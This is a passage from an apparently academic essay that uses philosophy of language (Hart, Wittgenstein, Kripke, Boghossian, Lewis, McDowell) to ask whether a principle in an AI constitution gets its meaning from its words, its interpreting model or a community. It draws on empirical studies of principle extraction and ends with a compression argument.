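Courts usually settle the meaning of a vague rule by deciding cases under it rather than by rewriting it, and later courts treat those decisions as precedents. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that the full meaning of a legal rule emerges as judges resolve its ambiguities in different situations, one at a time. He sees specifying values for AI models as the same problem. A principle such as "more concise" could likewise come with a short list of decided cases, including the one in which the person preferred the eight-step answer about the kettle.

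*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes an "AI Court" that would hear specific cases, apply the principles of an AI constitution and publish its rulings. Developers would use the rulings as anchoring examples in training, and difficult new cases would go back to the court. Someone who objected to a model's decision could argue that the precedent was wrong or that the present case was different. The rulings would give people something more definite to dispute than the phrase "less harmful".

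Both works are arguments rather than experiments, although Caputo points to two projects that develop the idea for language models, Case Repositories and Case Law Grounding. Experiments elsewhere in the field give some evidence on whether it would work. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions in a codebook, models followed the swapped definitions much better if they also saw examples with matching labels, so models do take a category's meaning from cases. In Han and Kim's experiment, control clauses received examples more often than disputed clauses (16 of 23, against 12 of 23), but agreement among judges hardly improved. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because all the judges had already agreed on those examples, whereas a precedent is useful for settling cases that could have gone either way.

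A fair test for extracted principles would attach to each principle a few pairs on which the panel disagreed, with the people's choices, and compare the result with attaching the same number of undisputed pairs. A third version would attach the disputed pairs with the choices reversed. If the models' votes on new pairs also reversed, the examples would be determining the principle's meaning and its wording would contribute little.

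### What each exception costs

All these remedies can add text, except filtering and the instructions on reading. The first ten plain principles that Clifford and colleagues list for AlpacaEval average nine words, and the first ten ICAI+ principles average about 17. If the rest are similar, a 30-principle constitution grows from about 270 words to about 500. Some of the extra words add no guidance. For example, one ICAI+ principle favours accurate, actionable instructions unless correctness is the main concern, in which case the reader should prioritize accuracy, which the principle already favours.

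The refiners in He and colleagues' work sometimes went much further. One of the trained models expanded the 15-word rule on privacy, reputation and property to 81 words, with a list that includes phone numbers, email addresses and social security numbers. The new rule also requires that "no individual or group is directly or indirectly identified", so a history answer that mentions Napoleon would break it. The longer rule is more definite, but it is further from anything the original could have meant.

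Exceptions also give readers more to disagree about. Suppose two readers agree 95% of the time on any single question about a case. If a principle has three exceptions, each of which needs its own judgment, they agree on all four questions only 81% of the time. With nine exceptions, they agree on all ten only 60% of the time. They would agree on the verdict more often, since they will sometimes reach the same one despite answering a question differently. An exception improves agreement only if it removes more disagreement than it adds. Han and Kim cite earlier studies in which examples and added context helped automated graders match people, while greater complexity and elaborations written by models made the match worse.

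He and colleagues note that drafters of laws choose between rigid rules that are easy to apply and loose standards that can handle unforeseen situations. Each exception makes a principle more rigid, because it comes from a case that has already occurred. With enough exceptions, the principle becomes a list of old cases under a general phrase. Readers who apply it will reproduce the judgments on those cases almost perfectly, but for any other case they will have to decide which old case it resembles most.

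## Whether a principle's content lies in its words or in its reader

Rewriting a principle replaces some of its words with others that someone still has to interpret. Suppose a developer adds a note to the principle from the opening case, "Select the response that is more concise and structured", telling interpreters to prefer fewer words unless the question calls for steps. Interpreters now have to decide which questions call for steps, and a further note on that point would need interpreting too.

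The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this regress in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*. Judges have canons of interpretation, like those that He and colleagues gave their models, but Hart observed that these canons are themselves general rules in general terms, so they can reduce uncertainty but cannot provide for their own interpretation. Examples also leave questions open. If a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is how to behave, the boy still has to work out whether he must use the same hand or put the hat under the seat. A decided case attached to a principle would have the same limit. The kettle case could stand for a preference for numbered steps, for structure in general, or just for longer answers.

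In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who is taught to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he understood the order as "add two up to 1,000, four up to 2,000, and so on", which fits everything he had been shown. As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises section 201 of the book, if following a rule were only a matter of interpreting it, any action would agree with the rule under some interpretation. Wittgenstein concluded that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and he connected this ability with training, custom and agreement.

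### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a famous argument in 1982. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You say 125. A sceptic claims that you should say 5, because the word "plus" in your past use meant "quus". Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, define it this way:

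$$x\ \text{quus}\ y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 = 125 but asks what made your word "plus" stand for addition. Your past sums fit both addition and the sceptic's alternative function. If you once told yourself to count two heaps together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. No feeling or mental image contains the answer to every future sum. Kripke also rejected the suggestion that your dispositions settle what you meant. He concluded that no fact about you makes it true that you meant addition rather than nothing.

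Kripke presented this sceptical argument as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he did not endorse it. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate that followed, stresses that the sceptic grants you complete knowledge of your own past behaviour, mind and body. The sceptic is therefore claiming that there is no fact about what you meant, rather than that you lack evidence of it.

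We can define "quoncise" in the same way, so that it favours the shorter answer when both are under 800 words and the more polite answer otherwise. If no answer in a dataset reaches 800 words, an interpreter that reads "concise" as "quoncise" will vote exactly as one that reads it normally does. Held-out pairs won't reveal the difference, because they come from the same source as the training pairs.

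Barman and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks in general, illustrating it with language models doing addition. The models were nearly perfect on numbers of lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often only delayed the collapse to still longer numbers. The experiment presupposes what the correct sums are, so it doesn't support the sceptic's conclusion, but it does show that a model can score almost perfectly on familiar cases without having learned the rule. A model's use of "concise" in unfamiliar cases can't be checked with a calculator, as its sums can.

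One study proposes testing separately whether a model can form a rule and whether it can apply one. It took 214 school maths problems, each paired with a variant that had a different story and different numbers, and asked models to write the general formula and then apply it to the new values. Researchers could test a model that interprets a principle in a similar way. They would ask it to write out how it reads the principle, then check its votes against that description on unusual pairs of answers, such as two very long ones.

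In the opening case, Interpreter 2 matched all three human choices and Interpreter 1 matched only one. If this pattern held over thousands of pairs, the principle would work well with Interpreter 2 and fail with Interpreter 1. Philosophers have several accounts of what determines a word's meaning, and these lead to different diagnoses of the case.

### Words with a public meaning

On the everyday view, words have meanings that a reader can get wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes this view as holding that people grasp a rule for each word they use, and that the rule determines how they ought to use the word from then on. The principle asks for concise and structured answers, and Interpreter 1 largely ignored "structured", so on this view it misapplied a good principle.

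The sceptic will ask what gives the words this meaning, since a dictionary only supplies more words. Boghossian replies that meaning may not consist of anything else. At most, the sceptic has shown that facts about meaning do not reduce to facts about behaviour or sensation. Kripke called it desperate to treat meaning as basic, but Boghossian finds no argument in Kripke that only reducible facts are real. Denying meaning is also hard to do consistently. If every claim that a sentence means something were false, no sentence would mean anything, including those claims, and a meaningless claim can't be false.

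Boghossian holds that we have to take the content of thoughts as basic, and that written words get their meaning through a complicated process involving people's beliefs and intentions. On this view, a principle that GPT-4o-mini wrote would presumably get its meaning from the people whose English the model learned, whether or not the model has a mind of its own.

A word with a public meaning can still leave many cases open. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of language open texture. People agree about whether the word applies in the plain cases. In the others, whoever applies the rule has to choose, by asking whether the case is close enough to the plain ones in the ways that matter. That choice can be reasonable even though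 the word's meaning does not determine it.

Hart's distinction suits extracted principles well. An interpreter that rates three rambling paragraphs about the capital of Australia as more concise than one line is wrong. But for the kettle question, "concise" favours the two-sentence answer and "structured" favours the eight-step one. The meanings of the two words don't settle which matters more, so it is hard to say that Interpreter 1 misread the principle there. Its neglect of structure in the poem is easier to criticise.

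A reader can also understand every word of a principle and still misapply it. Boghossian quotes the philosopher Crispin Wright, who points out that castling correctly in chess requires seeing how the pieces stand and knowing whether the rules permit the move from there. An interpreter that overlooks a paragraph in a long answer has missed part of what it is judging, though it may know exactly what the principle requires.

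### What one reader is disposed to do

The formula in Inverse Constitutional AI scores a constitution by the choices that one model makes with it. This fits a different view of a principle's content, although Findeis and colleagues don't present the formula as a theory of meaning. One could go further and hold that a principle's content for a given reader is the set of votes that reader would cast under it. On that view, the principle has one content for Interpreter 1 and another for Interpreter 2, and neither has misread it.

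Kripke objected that a person's dispositions are finite, whereas "plus" covers infinitely many sums. Boghossian replies that one can describe what a person would do under ideal conditions, just as physicists state laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed. He adds that only some idealisations are legitimate. For example, a tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would do so if it were much bigger and faster. The objection is weaker still for language models, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, which makes the number of possible pairs finite, though enormous.

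The more serious objection is that this view leaves no room for mistakes. Boghossian imagines someone who calls horses "horse" but, on dark nights, also uses the word for cows that look like horses. If the word means whatever the person applies it to, then it means "horse or horsey-looking cow", and the person has never been wrong. Similarly, if a model leans toward whichever answer comes first when judging which is more concise, then "concise" would partly mean "first" for that model.

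Defenders of dispositional theories reply that only a reader's dispositions under good conditions count. The philosopher Fred Dretske takes these to be the conditions under which the person learned the word, while others take them to be those in which the person's mental mechanisms work as evolution shaped them to. Boghossian argues that nobody can specify such conditions without assuming what the theory is meant to explain. A person may take a currawong for a magpie because he thinks magpies look like that, because he thinks there are only magpies in the area, or because someone told him it was one. Endlessly many beliefs could mislead him, and ruling them all out would already require an account of what makes a belief a belief about magpies.

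Researchers who study interpreters have to separate a model's errors from its understanding of a principle. They present each pair in both orders and repeat votes to average out noise, because they already know that "concise" has nothing to do with order or chance. A model's preference for long answers is harder to handle. Under the principle about "more detailed actionable steps", that preference could be a distortion or a way of understanding "detailed". Researchers can't correct for it until they have decided what "detailed" means, and they can't determine that from the model's votes.

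### What a community accepts and corrects

Kripke's Wittgenstein answers the sceptic by giving up the search for a fact about the individual that settles what he means. Instead, he says people are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus" roughly when Jones's sums agree with the ones they are inclined to give. A mistake is then a departure from what others do. Crispin Wright once defended a stronger version, in which communal agreement sets the standard and the community itself has no standard to meet. On this view, Interpreter 1 is wrong if English speakers in general would vote differently, however consistent its votes are.

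Boghossian objects that if a cow on a dark night can fool one person into calling it a horse, it can fool 17,000 similar people, and on the community view their verdict would then make it a horse. He also doubts that, in Kripke's version, agreement is what justifies crediting someone with understanding. Someone who knew that drink or old age was making them bad at arithmetic would require Jones to get the sums right, not to agree with them, before crediting him with understanding "plus".

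One reply is that a community's practice includes its corrections as well as its first reactions. People who misidentify a cow in the dark can correct themselves in daylight. Barman and colleagues describe Kripke's own answer in these terms, as an extension that survives a community's practice of correction. But somebody has to determine which second thoughts are corrections and which are new mistakes. Boghossian notes that a theory that has to separate the community's good dispositions from its bad ones still faces the problem that the community was supposed to solve.

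Extracted principles also raise the question of whose community counts. If panels of models qualified, "lack" might well mean "brief" among them, given how Google's models responded to the word. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) would exclude them, because it argues that following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. On this view, a machine can produce outputs that match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. Barman and colleagues draw a related contrast between a speaker, whom other people continually hold to a rule, and a model under test, which is checked only against a fixed record of past judgments.

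This contrast is less sharp than it looks, since developers correct models in training and users correct them in conversation. But researchers may not need to resolve it. Boghossian points out that following a rule, in the ordinary sense, is something one does intentionally, with a grasp of what the rule requires. Rule-following in this sense already presupposes meaning, so it can't explain where meaning comes from. The question that matters in Kripke's argument is whether an application is correct, and researchers can ask that about a model's vote without deciding whether the model was following a rule.

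The annotators may not have been following the principle when they made their choices. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that rules do not produce behaviour but are models of regularities people observe in it. This fits an extracted principle, which a model wrote afterwards to summarise the annotators' choices. If the principle is only a summary, the useful readings of it are those that reproduce the annotators' habits, and asking the annotators could, in theory, settle a disputed case.

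### Some readings are more natural than others

David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), looked for the answer in the things that words refer to. He argued that some properties mark real similarities between things, while others are gerrymandered, such as "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. He called the first kind more natural and held that natural properties are better candidates for what a word means. He thought that adding large numbers is going on in the same way and that quadding them is not, and he called quadding "worse by a disjunction". On this view, someone who uses "plus" without thinking specially about quaddition means addition by default.

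Unlike the others, this view avoids the regress, because its constraint doesn't depend on anything the reader says or thinks and so isn't another instruction that needs interpreting. But it requires believing in objective naturalness, about which philosophers disagree sharply. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, report that some have taken up the idea with enthusiasm, while others regard it as a grave turn for the worse in metaphysics.

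Naturalness rules out "quoncise", which has the added fault of being disjunctive. It helps less with actual disagreements between interpreters, because their readings tend to be about equally natural. "Uses fewer words" and "contains less padding" are both ordinary properties. If anything, a word count is the simpler of the two, so the view might favour a crude reading that most people would reject. Lewis could reasonably reply that naturalness is only one consideration, and that he allowed it to be traded off against others, such as how well a reading fits what people say. But then people's usage would settle most of the cases that matter here.

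Naturalness defined relative to a model may be more useful in practice. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Mistral-7B on answers that another model had revised according to one of four constitutions. Three drew on the main families of ethical theory, which judge actions by their consequences, by duties or by the virtues they express. The fourth described an assistant that is subordinate to human authority. Some copies were trained on safety examples of every kind, and others only on examples about harassment or only on examples about illegal acts.

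Even the narrowly trained copies became safer on a broad test, and they tended to endorse the ethical outlook of their constitution. But the constitutions that did best with broad training did not always do best with narrow training. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that an ethical perspective extends well to new cases if the model already formed a robust picture of it during pretraining on large amounts of general text.

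If they are right, a principle should transfer best between models that learned from similar text, and a principle that names a familiar outlook should transfer better than one made up of odd details. Lewis would not have accepted this as naturalness, since he denied that anyone's interest in a property makes it natural. The evidence also comes from only one small model, and it is indirect because the constitutions shaped that model's training data, whereas an interpreter reads a principle in its prompt.

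### Whether moral judgment fits into rules

These views all assume that a suitable principle exists and ask what gives it its meaning. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) doubts that one exists for ethics. On McDowell's account, a good person reliably sees what a situation calls for, and nobody can write that ability down as a set of rules. Anyone who tried, however carefully, would find cases where applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to continue a number series to argue that even this depends on reactions people share, so it is a mistake to demand a firmer basis for moral reasoning than arithmetic has.

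A lecture handout, *Virtue and reason III* (2019), presents an argument about hard cases. When two people have given all their reasons and still disagree, one of them may be left saying "You just don't see it." If moral principles settled every case by deduction, the other person would only have failed to work something out, and the case would not really be hard. So if some cases really are hard, moral judgment is not a matter of deducing verdicts from principles.

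For principle extraction, this implies that a list of moral principles will keep failing on new cases, however many exceptions it includes. It also suggests why a short principle such as "Be kind" might be enough guidance for a reader who already sees what kindness requires, but almost useless to other readers. If a model did well with that principle, the main reason would be what it had learned from human writing.

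McDowell's conclusion may be too general. *Virtues and rules* describes complaints about "mechanical" rules as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy, and few defenders of moral rules would want anyone to apply them without judgment. Hart thought the need for judgment varied with the subject. A rule against killing works because very few circumstances outweigh the value of a life, and exceptions such as self-defence can be listed in fairly simple terms. The circumstances in which people must take care to avoid accidents vary too much for such a rule, so the law requires "reasonable" care and leaves courts to work out what that is. Extraction might therefore succeed for judgments about killing and do badly for judgments about tact.

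Caputo similarly asks whether natural language can specify in advance how an AI model should act in truly new situations. The accuracy figures for chatbot preferences cannot settle this question. A constitution that reproduces 65% of people's choices may fall short because written rules cannot fully capture taste, because the annotators were inconsistent, or because its list of principles was poor.

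### What each view predicts about the opening case

The views differ most clearly in their predictions about what happens when a third model or a person replaces Interpreter 2, or when the principle is reworded. The table assumes that the third model is competent and that the new wording means the same as the original in ordinary English.

| View | Third model | Reworded principle | Human reader |
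|---|---|---|---|
| Words have a public meaning | Votes like whichever interpreter read the words correctly, at least in plain cases | Same votes | Same as the third model, apart from slips |
| Content is one reader's dispositions | No prediction, so it needs its own test | May behave as a new principle | No prediction |
| A community's practice fixes content | Correct if it matches what people accept after discussion | Works if people treat the two wordings as equivalent | One person can be wrong, but people together set the standard |
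| Natural readings win | Settles on the most natural property that fits ordinary usage | Works if it picks out the same property | Settles on the same property |
| Moral competence does not fit into rules | Works if it shares the judges' sense of what matters | Makes little difference | Works for someone who shares the judges' outlook |

Suppose ten models and thirty people were given several wordings, and nearly all sided with Interpreter 2. Most of the views would have predicted roughly this result. A supporter of the dispositional view could explain it as a coincidence of many readers happening to be alike, but would have had no reason to expect it. Scattered votes that changed with each new wording would fit that view much better.

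A split between models and people would be the most informative result. If the models all read "concise" as "short" and people all read it as "free of padding", a supporter of community practice would call the models wrong, as long as only people belong to the community. A supporter of natural readings would have to explain why one group missed the more natural property. In the measured results, models disagree only in part, since they seem to share a reading on most votes and differ on a minority. This roughly fits Hart's picture of plain and open cases, though it doesn't rule out the other views.

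### The argument from compression

One way to try to avoid the philosophical question is to treat a principle as a compressed description. On this view, if a few words reproduce hundreds of choices, they must have captured a real pattern, which should not depend on who describes it. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov proved independently in the 1960s, gives this idea mathematical support.

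Let $K_U(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest description from which a reader $U$ can reconstruct the data $x$. Here a reader is a computer or programming language that can run any program. For any two such readers $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that, for all data $x$,

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c_{UV}$$

To prove this, we can describe $x$ to $U$ by sending a program that makes $U$ imitate $V$, then $V$'s shortest description of $x$. The constant is the length of the imitation program, which doesn't depend on $x$. Since the same holds in the other direction, the lengths of the two shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed amount. For a very long $x$, that amount hardly matters.

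Principles and the judgments behind them are very short. A constitution of 150 words, at about six characters a word and eight bits a character, is 7,200 bits long. If the other reader is a language model, the imitation program may have to include the whole model. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 112 billion bits, more than 15 million times the length of the constitution. A guarantee that two descriptions differ in length by at most 112 billion bits is useless for a text of 7,200 bits.

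The theorem would be little help even if the constant were small. It compares the length of the shortest description for one reader with the length of the shortest for another, but these can be different texts, and a text that works for one reader may not work for the other. For example, "Gift" is the same length in English and German, but in German it means "poison".

These constitutions are also not compressions in the strict sense. The largest training sets in Clifford and colleagues' study had 800 pairs, and recording 800 choices between two answers takes at most 800 bits. A 150-word constitution takes 7,200 bits, nine times as many. If an interpreter matches 65% of the choices, recording the rest as corrections takes about 0.93 bits per choice instead of 1, which saves about 53 bits over 800 choices. At that rate, the savings would equal the constitution's length only after about 109,000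 choices. Compressing the English to roughly one bit per character would lower this to nearly 14,000 choices, still far more than any of these constitutions had to summarise. A constitution can be useful without being a compression, but its shortness is then no evidence that it captures a pattern any reader would recognise.

Lewis noticed a similar problem with simplicity in science. Any theory can be stated as a single short axiom if one invents a word that applies to everything in exactly those worlds where the theory is true. He therefore required a vocabulary that refers only to natural properties. An argument from compression needs a similar restriction, because a model can have a short expression for almost anything if its training happened to give it one. The argument therefore depends on the view that some readings are more natural than others, and can't replace it.

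The constant is only an upper limit, and two real models are usually far more alike than two arbitrary computers. Interpreter 1 might vote like Interpreter 2 after reading one extra line, such as "read 'structured' as 'has a list'", which takes about 260 bits. Researchers could measure the difference by searching for the shortest instruction that makes one model vote like another on a set of pairs, then checking whether the votes also match on new pairs. If one sentence is enough, they can add it to the principle. If it takes pages of instructions and examples, most of what made the principle work was in the model being imitated.
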